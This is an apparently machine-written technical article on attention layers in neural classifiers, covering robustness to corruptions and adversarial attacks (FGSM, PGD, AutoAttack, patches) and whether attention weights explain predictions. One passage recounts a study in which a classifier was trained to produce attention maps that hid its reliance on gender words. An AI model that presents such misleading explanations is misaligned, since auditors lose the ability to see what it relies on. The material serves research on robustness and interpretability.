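# Attention mechanisms in neural classifiers: robustness and interpretability

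## Attention layers, robustness and interpretability defined

A neural classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a film review, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. An attention layer in such a network computes weights from the input and uses them to combine or rescale features, the intermediate numbers that later layers use to determine the class. The network's parameters stay fixed after training, but the attention weights change with the input. Engineers first added attention layers to improve accuracy. Many have since hoped that these layers would also make predictions hold up when something disturbs the input, and that the weights would show people what a prediction is based on.

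### How an attention layer works

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, describe the calculation in terms of queries, keys and values, all of which are vectors. Each unit of the input, for instance each word, has a key and a value. The layer compares a query with every key and obtains a score for each. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

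$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so keys with 64 entries give raw scores with a standard deviation of 8. Softmax would then put nearly all the weight on one item, and the training gradients would almost vanish. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ prevents this.

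Suppose a classifier judges the three-word review "dreadful slow film", and the words' attention scores are 2, 1 and 0. In practice, each word's value is a vector, but this example uses single numbers, and negative ones count towards a negative verdict.

| Word | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dreadful | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | −3 | −2.00 |
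| slow | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | −1 | −0.24 |
| film | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

The layer outputs −2.24. If the score of "film" rises to 2 and nothing else changes, the weight of "dreadful" drops from 0.67 to 0.42, because the weights are shares of a fixed total. "Film" now also has a weight of 0.42 but still contributes nothing because its value is zero, so a word's weight is not the same as its contribution.

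Some attention layers, especially those for images, multiply each location or each channel (the output of one filter across the whole image) by a weight without summing the results.

### Origins, and why the weights looked like an explanation

The mechanism comes from machine translation. Translation networks of the early 2010s encoded a whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector, and their output got worse as sentences got longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a vector for every source word instead. Before producing each word of the translation, their network took a weighted sum of those vectors. A small neural network computed the scores that determined the weights, where Vaswani and colleagues later used a dot product. Trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the network scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure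 of overlap with human translations, compared with 17.82 for the fixed-vector network.

Bahdanau and colleagues also plotted the weights as a grid, with source words along one side and translated words along the other. For "European Economic Area", the grid matched "Area" to "zone" and then the other two words in reverse order, as French word order requires. The network had not been trained on any word alignments, yet the grid looked much like what a bilingual person would draw.

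Researchers soon added attention to text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examine a design in which an encoder network turns each word into a vector, an attention layer takes a weighted sum of these vectors, and a last layer computes the class from the sum. Researchers then added attention to image classifiers, inspired by human vision. In *Impact of Attention on Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Agrawal, Sonbhadra and colleagues (2021) point out that people take in a scene through a sequence of partial glimpses and concentrate on the important parts.

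The transformer of 2017 dropped recurrent and convolutional layers and relied on self-attention instead. In self-attention, every token (a word piece, or a patch of the picture in image models) supplies a query, a key and a value, so that each token gets weights over all the others. Several such calculations, or heads, run side by side in each layer, and Vaswani and colleagues used eight. The base version of BERT, a widely used text transformer, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 grids of weights for every sentence.

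People understandably took attention weights for an explanation. The weights require no extra computation, are positive and add up to one, and there is one for each word, so anyone can use them to colour in the text. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, add that the maps resemble human reading patterns, whereas the internal state of a recurrent network has no such recognisable form. Jain and Wallace show a negative film review in which the largest weight falls on "waste". They concede that it is tempting to hold that word responsible for the verdict, but they dispute the inference. One reason for caution is that the layer usually weights the encoder's output vectors, each of which already contains information from neighbouring words, as Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) note in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*.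 The weight on the vector at "waste" is therefore only loosely a weight on the word itself.

### Two meanings of "attention"

The literature uses "attention" for two largely unrelated things, the set of weights in an attention layer and a saliency map. A saliency map is a heatmap computed after the model produces its output, to estimate which parts of the input affected that output. Grad-CAM, a common example, works even on networks with no attention layer. It takes the gradient of one class's score with respect to the feature maps of a convolutional layer, weights each map by its average gradient, and adds the weighted maps into a coarse heatmap.

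Attention weights are part of the forward calculation, so overwriting them alters what later layers receive, whereas a saliency map is a measurement that can be discarded without changing the prediction. The two look alike when displayed over an image. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reproduces a comparison that shows raw attention weights and Grad-CAM heatmaps, a type of saliency map, one below the other over the same photographs.

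Work on robustness also uses "attention" loosely. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) describes a sticker that misleads "the models' attention", although the target is ResNet-50, a convolutional network without an attention layer. Agrawal and colleagues list several "attention based" defences, one of which just masks out the background of each image before training. Readers who see a claim that attention improved robustness therefore have to check what changed in the network.

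### Corruptions, small perturbations and patches

Robustness also covers several properties, and a network can have one without the others.

Common corruptions are image disturbances that no attacker has chosen, such as noise, blur, fog and compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced a widely used test for them, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 types of corruption at five severities to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled image collection. Networks may not be trained on those corruptions. The score, mean corruption error, divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older classifier, for each type of corruption and then averages over the types. AlexNet scores 100 by construction and ResNet-50 scores 76.7, but ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against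 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the extra errors that corruption causes, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to the ResNets. An attention module that raises clean accuracy can likewise lower the mean corruption error without making the network degrade any less under corruption.

Small adversarial perturbations are changes that an attacker computes for the network at hand, within a perturbation budget $\epsilon$. The usual measure is the $L_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. For small colour images a common budget is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Budgets need a sanity check: with more than 0.5 on the second scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the difference between the two kinds of robustness into formulas, for a classifier $f$, an input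 $x$ with correct class $y$, and a set $C$ of corruptions:

$$\text{corruptions: } \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{adversary: } \; \min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

The first is an average and the second a worst case. (Read literally, the second formula allows one $\delta$ for all images. In practice attackers compute a new one for each image, which is harsher.)

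Good average performance is weak evidence of good worst-case performance, as a linear model shows. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a score $w \cdot x$ and a perturbation that moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the score shifts by $\epsilon m n$. For 10,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the shift is 10. If the signs are random instead, the changes mostly cancel and the shift is typically about 0.1. This makes it unsurprising that networks can withstand random noise yet remain vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, a result that *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites from earlier work.

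An adversarial patch is a visible sticker. The attacker can change a small region of the image without limit but cannot alter the rest, so the natural way to limit the attack is by the region's area. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, optimised one patch over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in new scenes. They photographed a banana on a table, and the image classifier VGG16 classified the photo as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed the printed patch beside the banana, it classified the photo as "toaster" with 99% confidence. Defences against small changes to every pixel do not necessarily work against patches.

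Text has no direct counterpart to a pixel change of 0.03, so attackers swap words for near-synonyms, as in the TextFooler attack that Mondal and Jagtap describe, or insert distracting sentences.

### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. A stronger attack within the same budget can only lower it, so every published figure is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and how close the figure is to that worst case depends on the attack.

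The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, applies the linear argument to a whole network. It computes the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the input and takes one step of full size:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. Its designers wanted speed and did not aim for the best possible attack, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses.

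Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. After each step it moves the image back inside the budget if needed, and it often starts from a random point within the budget. PGD can lower accuracy noticeably more than FGSM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a robust network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 out of 255. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20.

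PGD can also fail, making a weak network look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to its fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, so the adversarial examples remain. But the probability of the chosen class then comes so close to one that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD can't use it to find a direction. This is called gradient masking, and something similar could happen in the softmax of an attention layer.

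Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and counts an input as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that ignores the scale of the class scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients, which makes it useful against gradient masking. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026) still called it a popular benchmark, alongside a checklist that also includes testing with adaptive attacks, which a tester designs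 against the particular defence.

### Adversarial training

The main defence trains the network on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed perturbation $\delta$. The outer minimization is ordinary training on inputs perturbed this way. If the loss were small for every allowed perturbation, no attack within the budget could succeed. In practice, PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the guarantee is also approximate.

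Adversarial training takes more computing time than ordinary training and lowers accuracy on clean images. With seven PGD steps, each parameter update takes about eight forward and backward passes instead of one. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the same architecture reached 87.3% accuracy with adversarial training and 95.2% without it.

The method used to approximate the maximum makes a large difference to robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM examples of handwritten digits, which reduced the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size reduced it only to 86.2%. Yet Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with FGSM at larger budgets had no robustness to PGD, because they had overfitted to the narrow set of examples that a single step produces.

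### Faithful and plausible explanations

People often confuse two ways an explanation can be good. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the prediction is wrong.

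Neither property implies the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. They also think no explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, and that researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs.

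Pruthi and colleagues produced a real case of a plausible explanation that is not faithful. Their classifiers had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The experimenters cut the numbers of female surgeons and male physicians to a tenth, so that words such as "she" and "Mr." helped to predict the job. A recurrent network with an attention layer reached 96.4% accuracy, or 93.3% when it trained on text without the gender words, and it placed 50.3% of its attention weight on those words. Then they trained it again with an added penalty,

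$$-\lambda \log(1 - a)$$

where $a$ is the share of attention on gender words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The share fell to 0.08%. Accuracy stayed at 96.4%, well above what the network could manage without gender, so it was evidently still using it. The recurrent connections allow information about gender to flow into the vectors of neighbouring words, where the penalty does not reach. People who saw the resulting highlights believed that the model took no account of gender.

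The experimenters used a penalty in training to make this network's attention weights misleading. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary attention weights are wrong. It does show that an auditor can't conclude that a model is ignoring a word just because the word's weight is close to zero.

### The two claims

The first claim is that attention makes a classifier more robust. The usual argument, by analogy with human vision, is that a network giving more weight to the important parts of an image should suffer less from disturbances elsewhere. However, an attacker can also disturb the features from which the layer computes its weights. A fair test compares the same network with and without the attention layer, using the same training, attack and budget, and measures both clean and robust accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues ran roughly this comparison,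 and the result varied by dataset.

The second claim, that attention makes a classifier easier to understand, has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that attention maps are plausible, meaning that people find them sensible and helpful. Vaswani and colleagues came close to this version when they wrote that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" and supported the statement with example maps. The strong version is that the weights faithfully show what a prediction depended on. Someone looking for ideas about where a model goes wrong needs only the weak version, since they will test those ideas anyway, but someone who has to certify that a hiring model ignores gender needs the strong one.

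## Choosing an attention module and where to insert it

Most attention modules for image classifiers are small blocks added to an existing convolutional network. At any point in the network, the features form an array of numbers $F$ with $C$ channels, each a grid of $H \times W$ locations. A module may compute one weight per channel, per location, per individual number or per pair of locations. This choice affects how much computation the module needs and whether its weights can be drawn as a heatmap over the image.

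Researchers usually compare attention modules on ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks in four stages. From the first stage to the last, the feature map shrinks from 56 × 56 locations to 7 × 7, while the number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048. Each block computes a correction on one branch and adds it to the block's input, which travels along a shortcut.

### Weights over channels: SE and ECA

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, introduced the squeeze-and-excitation (SE) block. It averages each channel over all locations, passes the $C$ averages through a small two-layer network, and multiplies each channel by the resulting weight:

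$$z_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} F_{c,i,j}, \qquad s = \sigma\big(W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 z)\big), \qquad F'_{c,i,j} = s_c\,F_{c,i,j}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $W_1$ compresses the $C$ averages into $C/r$ numbers, usually with $r = 16$, and $W_2$ expands them back to $C$. The two matrices together have $2C^2/r$ parameters. In ResNet-50, this adds about 2.5 million parameters to the original 25 million but increases the arithmetic by only 0.26%. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.20% to 76.71%.

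Hu and colleagues chose a sigmoid so that several channels could have high weights at once. For the film review's scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, whereas sigmoids give 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. If the last score rises to 2, its sigmoid weight rises to 0.88 and the other two stay the same, while under softmax the first weight drops to 0.42 because the weights must sum to 1. Since sigmoid gates rescale each feature separately, a gate of 0.9 is weak evidence that a channel matters. All the other gates may also be 0.9, and later layers can cancel out a factor that is the same for every image.

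Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *ECA-Net*, objected to the compression step. Because $W_1$ mixes all the channels into a few numbers, a channel's weight has only an indirect link to that channel's own average. Their efficient channel attention (ECA) slides one short filter along the list of averages instead:

$$s = \sigma\big(\text{Conv1D}_k(z)\big), \qquad k = \left|\frac{\log_2 C + 1}{2}\right|_{\text{odd}}$$

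The subscript means the nearest odd number. With 256 channels, $k$ is 5, so each weight depends on the channel's own average and those of the two neighbours on either side. All channels share the same five parameters, and ECA adds fewer than a hundred parameters to ResNet-50 in total. With $k$ fixed at 3, ECA reached 77.43% on ImageNet. A version with no parameters, $s = \sigma(z)$, reached 76.00%. The comparison's figures for plain ResNet-50 and SE are identical to those Hu and colleagues had published, so it probably mixes training runs from two laboratories.

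Neither module gives a heatmap over the input, because the block copies the same channel weight to every location, as the notation in *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* (2026) shows. The reader gets a list of up to 2,048 numbers, each belonging to an unlabelled filter. These lists can still be informative when averaged over many images. Hu and colleagues averaged the gates over 50 images each of goldfish, pugs, planes and cliffs. The four classes had nearly the same gates in the early stages, and the gates differed more by class deeper in the network. But in one of the last blocks most gates were close to one, so the module hardly changed its input. Siomos, Passerat-Palmbach and Tarroni (2024), in *An Architecture Built for Federated Learning*, similarly found that the last SE module passed its input through unchanged when several parties trained a network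 jointly without pooling their data. This is worth checking for before interpreting any gates.

### Weights over locations: CBAM and SimAM

The convolutional block attention module, which Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, proposed, first weights the channels and then the locations:

$$M_c = \sigma\big(\text{MLP}(\text{AvgPool}(F)) + \text{MLP}(\text{MaxPool}(F))\big), \qquad F' = M_c \odot F$$

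$$M_s = \sigma\big(f^{7\times7}[\text{AvgPool}(F');\,\text{MaxPool}(F')]\big), \qquad F'' = M_s \odot F'$$

Here $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication. The first line is an SE block that also uses each channel's maximum, and MLP is the small two-layer network. In the second line, the module takes the average and the maximum across channels at every location, and a 7 × 7 convolution turns the two resulting grids into one grid of weights.

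$M_s$ is a heatmap, one for each block, though in the last stage it has only 7 × 7 cells. It contributes little to accuracy. In Woo and colleagues' runs, plain ResNet-50 reached 75.44% and SE reached 76.86%. Adding the maxima raised this to 77.20%, and adding the location weights raised it to 77.34%, so the heatmap accounts for 0.14 of the 1.90 points gained. Computing the channel and location weights in parallel gave 77.05%, which is lower than the result without location weights.

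Woo and colleagues published heatmaps to show that CBAM makes a network focus on the object. These are Grad-CAM maps, which indicate where the network's late features support the class. They do not show $M_s$ itself, which may highlight different regions.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *SimAM*, compute a weight for every individual number in the block, without any trained parameters. The idea comes from neuroscience, where the most informative neurons tend to be those that fire differently from their neighbours. For a feature value $t$ in a channel with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, an "energy" $e$ measures how poorly $t$ stands out:

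$$e = \frac{4(v+\lambda)}{(t-\mu)^2 + 2v + 2\lambda}, \qquad \text{weight} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{e}\right) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{4(v+\lambda)} + \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant. The rewritten form on the right makes the behaviour easy to see. A value equal to the channel's mean gets the lowest possible weight, $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$. At two standard deviations from the mean the weight is about 0.82, and at three about 0.94. SimAM can thus never remove a feature, and it treats a value far below the mean like one far above it. Yang and colleagues average the weights over channels to draw a heatmap, which shows what is unusual within the layer. The formula contains nothing about the class, although the surrounding convolutions do learn with the module in place.

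### Softmax modules: non-local blocks and attention pooling

A non-local block relates every location to every other. Wang, Girshick and colleagues (2017), in *Non-local Neural Networks*, developed it mainly for video. With $x_i$ for the features at location $i$, the most common version is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\theta(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)}}{\sum_k e^{\theta(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_k)}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,g(x_j), \qquad z_i = W_z y_i + x_i$$

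The learned linear maps $\theta$, $\phi$ and $g$ produce queries, keys and values, so the block computes the transformer's self-attention without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If $W_z$ starts at zero, inserting the block into a trained network does not change the network's output at first.

The number of attention weights grows with the square of the number of locations. A 7 × 7 grid needs 2,401, a 14 × 14 grid needs 38,416, and a 56 × 56 grid needs almost ten million. This is a good reason to use only a few blocks and to put them late in the network.

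Each location has its own attention map, so a 14 × 14 grid yields 196 maps and no single heatmap for the image. Wang, Girshick and colleagues illustrated their block by picking a starting point and drawing arrows to the 20 positions with the highest weights. They also replaced the softmax with plain dot products divided by the number of locations, with little effect on the results. Those weights can be negative and need not add up to one, so they cannot be read as shares. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking Efficacy of Softmax for Lightweight Non-Local Neural Networks* that softmax maps depend heavily on the length of the key vectors, so a location may get a high weight because its features are large, regardless of how it relates to the query. Replacing the softmax with a scaling factor improved accuracy on three small-image datasets.

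Attention pooling sits near the end of a network and condenses all locations into one vector for the classifier. Jetley, Lord and colleagues (2018), in *Learn to Pay Attention*, score each local feature vector $\ell_i$ against a vector $g$ that summarises the whole image:

$$c_i = u\cdot(\ell_i + g) \;\;\text{or}\;\; c_i = \ell_i\cdot g, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{c_i}}{\sum_j e^{c_j}}, \qquad g_a = \sum_i a_i\,\ell_i$$

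The classifier receives only $g_a$. In the first version, $u \cdot g$ is the same for every location and cancels out in the softmax, so the weights depend only on how well each $\ell_i$ matches the learned vector $u$. This fits Jetley and colleagues' description of $u$ as a general concept of "objectness". Only the second version uses the rest of the image to score a location.

With pooling at one layer, the accuracy of the convolutional network VGG on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, rose from 69.38% to 76.30% using the first version and to 75.78% using the second. Jetley and colleagues also moved two of the network's pooling layers and added two convolutional layers, so attention may not account for all of the improvement.

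The same formula works for words in a text classifier, as in the design that Jain and Wallace examine, and for patches in an image transformer. This module is the easiest of these to interpret because it produces a single map whose weights sum to one, and those weights apply to everything the classifier receives. It loses this advantage if the classifier also receives $g$ directly. Even if the classifier doesn't, the cautions about interpreting word weights also apply to location weights.

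### What the modules cost and gain

Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each of the four gating modules under the same settings, and timed the networks on one image at a time:

| Module | Weights range over | Extra parameters | Accuracy | Images per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0 | 76.34% | 89 |
| SE | channels | 2.5 million | 77.51% | 64 |
| ECA | channels | 88 | 77.17% | 64 |
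| CBAM | channels, then locations | 2.5 million | 77.63% | 33 |
| SimAM | individual features | 0 | 77.45% | 64 |

All four modules add negligible arithmetic, yet SE, ECA and SimAM each cut the speed by 28% and CBAM cuts it by 63%, so counting operations is a poor way to estimate the delay. The modules' accuracies are within half a point of each other. ECA beats plain ResNet-50 by 0.83 points here, compared with 2.28 in its original paper, mostly because the plain network was more accurate this time.

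Differences of half a point in accuracy can come from chance. When Yang and colleagues trained each of their networks five times on CIFAR-100, the standard deviation between runs reached 0.65 points. On a very wide network, CBAM lowered average accuracy from 81.31% to 80.54%. Anyone choosing a module for accuracy should therefore train each candidate several times on their own data. In *MaxGlaViT*, Yurdakul, Uyar and Taşdemir (2025) tried SE, ECA and CBAM in the first layers of a transformer that grades glaucoma from eye photographs. They kept ECA, which raised accuracy from 87.93% to 89.01%, a gain small enough to need confirmation from repeated runs. Better accuracy also doesn't imply robustness. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification*, Cánovas-Rodríguez, González-Illán and colleagues (2026) found that CBAM did not by itself protect their classifiers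 when the photographs came from a new orchard.

### Placement by accuracy

Hu and colleagues added SE blocks to individual stages of ResNet-50, using a longer training schedule that brought the plain network to 76.70% top-1 accuracy. Accuracy was 76.97% with blocks in the first stage alone, 76.96% in the second, 77.32% in the third, and 77.72% in all four. The last stage holds most of the extra parameters because it has the most channels, but its gates were often close to one. Removing its SE blocks lowered top-5 accuracy (the share of images with the right class among the five best guesses) by less than 0.1 points and cut the extra parameters from about 10% of the network to 4%.

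The module's position within a block matters less, provided it comes before the residual branch and the shortcut are added. Three such positions gave accuracies between 77.72% and 77.80%, while placing the module after the addition gave 77.22%.

These experiments show where inserting a module raises average accuracy, but not whether the features it emphasises favour the correct class.

### From reweighted features to the decision

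Puhan and Priya (2026), in *Understanding the Effect of Visual Attention in CNNs*, take up that question. They treat a gating module as a disturbance of the features. If the module multiplies $F$ by weights $W$, the change is

$$\delta F = W \odot F - F = (W - 1) \odot F$$

For each image they take the network's score for the right class, $z_y$, and its score for the strongest rival, $z_c$. The margin $M = z_y - z_c$ is positive when the right class beats that rival. To get the actual effect of the module, they run the rest of the trained network with and without it and subtract one margin from the other. To predict the effect, they use the gradient of the margin with respect to the features, $d = \nabla_F M$, calculated with the module switched off:

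$$\Delta M = M(F + \delta F) - M(F), \qquad \widehat{\Delta M} = d \cdot \delta F$$

The Decision Alignment Score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\Psi = \frac{d \cdot \delta F}{\|d\|\,\|\delta F\|}, \qquad \text{so that} \quad \widehat{\Delta M} = \|d\|\,\|\delta F\|\,\Psi$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. A positive score means the module moves the features in a direction that widens the margin, and a score near zero means even a large change in the features should have little effect on the margin.

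Suppose a layer has two features, with values 2 and 3, and the module gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.5. Then $\delta F$ is (−0.2, −1.5). If the second feature favours the rival class, with $d = (1, -0.5)$, the predicted margin rises by 0.55 and the score is 0.33. If the second feature supports the right class, with $d = (1, 0.5)$, the margin falls by 0.95 and the score is −0.56. The attention weights are the same in both cases, so a map of them would be too.

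The prediction is exact as long as no ReLU in the later layers switches on or off, because between switches the rest of the network is a linear function plus a constant. How often it holds up in practice is an empirical matter. Puhan and Priya tested SimAM and CBAM on CIFAR-100 with five networks, training on 45,000 images, choosing the best checkpoint on 5,000 more, and testing on 10,000. They first put a module in every block, which gave these accuracies:

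| Network | No attention | SimAM in every block | CBAM in every block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 76.88% | 77.33% | 76.19% |
| ResNet-20 | 68.19% | 68.07% | 68.34% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.96% | 79.11% | 77.82% |
| ResNet-56 | 70.54% | 71.44% | 71.81% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.04% | 70.07% | 71.26% |

Each module helped four networks and hurt one. Puhan and Priya report no spread over repeated runs, but Yang and colleagues do, for almost the same training recipe. Judging by those spreads, CBAM's loss of 0.69 points in ResNet-18 could be chance, but SimAM's gain of 3.15 points in ResNet-50 is much too large to be chance. However, plain ResNet-50 did worse here than the much smaller ResNet-18, so it may have trained badly and left more room for improvement than usual.

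In these networks, Puhan and Priya switched off only the last module and left the earlier ones running. Predicted and actual margin changes agreed well, with correlations between 0.90 and 1.00. They then trained versions of ResNet-18 with a single module, placed at the end of one of its four stages:

| Stage with the module | SimAM: accuracy | SimAM: correlation of predicted and actual change | CBAM: accuracy | CBAM: correlation of predicted and actual change |
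| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 77.99% | −0.16 | 76.73% | −0.04 |
| Second | 76.66% | 0.28 | 76.52% | 0.68 |
| Third | 77.01% | 0.92 | 76.52% | 0.77 |
| Last | 76.39% | 1.00 | 76.45% | 1.00 |

The gradient predicts the module's effect almost perfectly at the last stage but poorly at the first. For SimAM at the first stage, the prediction had the right sign for only 35% of the images, and the alignment score had a correlation of −0.14 with the actual margin change, compared with 0.97 at the last stage. The likely reason is that an early module switches more of the later ReLUs on or off. An early SimAM module flipped 36% of the later units on average, while one at the last stage flipped 8%. The number of remaining layers probably matters too, since only 6% flipped at the third stage, yet the correlation was slightly lower than at the last.

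A high correlation is also not enough by itself. CBAM at the second stage has a correlation of 0.68, but its predictions missed the actual margin change by 14.39 on average, compared with 0.03 at the last stage.

The module with the best accuracy in the table, 77.99%, is the one whose effect cannot be predicted from the gradient, so predictability does not indicate where a module will improve accuracy most. The single-module versions of CBAM were all slightly less accurate than the plain network, which reached 76.88%. Predictability is useful for explaining individual decisions, and late placement is better for that purpose.

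The layers after the module were trained with it in place, so switching it off gives them features unlike those in training. $\Delta M$ therefore measures only how much a trained network relies on its module. That reliance can be high even if a network trained without the module would have done equally well.

Emphasising a feature may not help the network classify an image correctly, because the effect depends on which class the later layers use that feature to support, and the attention weights contain no information about that. For a late module, an engineer can check whether the emphasis helps on any labelled image by computing one gradient. For an early module, the only reliable way to check is to run the network with and without the module.

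## How a perturbation passes through an attention layer

The output of an attention layer is a weighted sum, $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$, so a disturbance of the input can change it in two ways. It can alter the values $v_i$, or it can alter the scores and, through them, the weights $a_i$. For small changes, the product rule separates the two routes:

$$do = \underbrace{\sum_i a_i\,dv_i}_{\text{through the values}} + \underbrace{\sum_i v_i\,da_i}_{\text{through the scores}}$$

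Averaging the values often damps a perturbation, but the perturbation can be amplified if it changes the scores. People who expect attention to improve robustness are usually thinking of the averaging.

### Through the values

Suppose every token's value carries independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the weights stay fixed. Variances of independent noise add up, so the noise in the output has standard deviation

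$$\sigma_{\text{out}} = \sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i a_i^2}$$

With equal weights over 100 tokens, the output noise is $\sigma/10$, a tenfold reduction. If one token has a weight of 0.9 and the other 99 share the remaining 0.1 equally, the output noise is $0.90\sigma$, a reduction of only about a tenth, and nearly all of it comes from that one token.

But averaging also dilutes the evidence, so equal weights work well only if the evidence is spread out too. Suppose only one token contains evidence for the class. It has 3 units of evidence, and the noise in each token has a standard deviation of 1. Equal weights over 100 tokens pass on 0.03 units of evidence with noise of 0.1. A weight of 0.9 on the right token passes on 2.7 units with noise of 0.9. The noise is nine times larger, but the ratio of evidence to noise is ten times better.

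The noise also has to be independent across values. If a disturbance shifts every value by the same amount, the output shifts by that amount whatever the weights are, because the weights add up to one. An attacker can deliberately align the changes this way, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, so we can infer little about adversarial perturbations from the tenfold reduction.

Damage to a single image patch is a more favourable case. If the attention weights stay fixed, the damage is scaled by that patch's weight, which is about 0.5% when 196 patches are weighted equally. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) compares convolutional networks with vision transformers (ViTs). The ViTs were more robust to naturally corrupted patches, because their attention largely ignored those patches, but less robust to adversarial patches, because their attention shifted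 towards them.

### Through the scores

To see how a patch can do that, take the softmax weights $a_i = e^{s_i}/Z$ with $Z = \sum_k e^{s_k}$. Changing the score $s_j$ always changes $Z$, but it changes the numerator only if $i = j$. The quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = \frac{\delta_{ij}\,e^{s_i}Z - e^{s_i}e^{s_j}}{Z^2} = a_i(\delta_{ij} - a_j)$$

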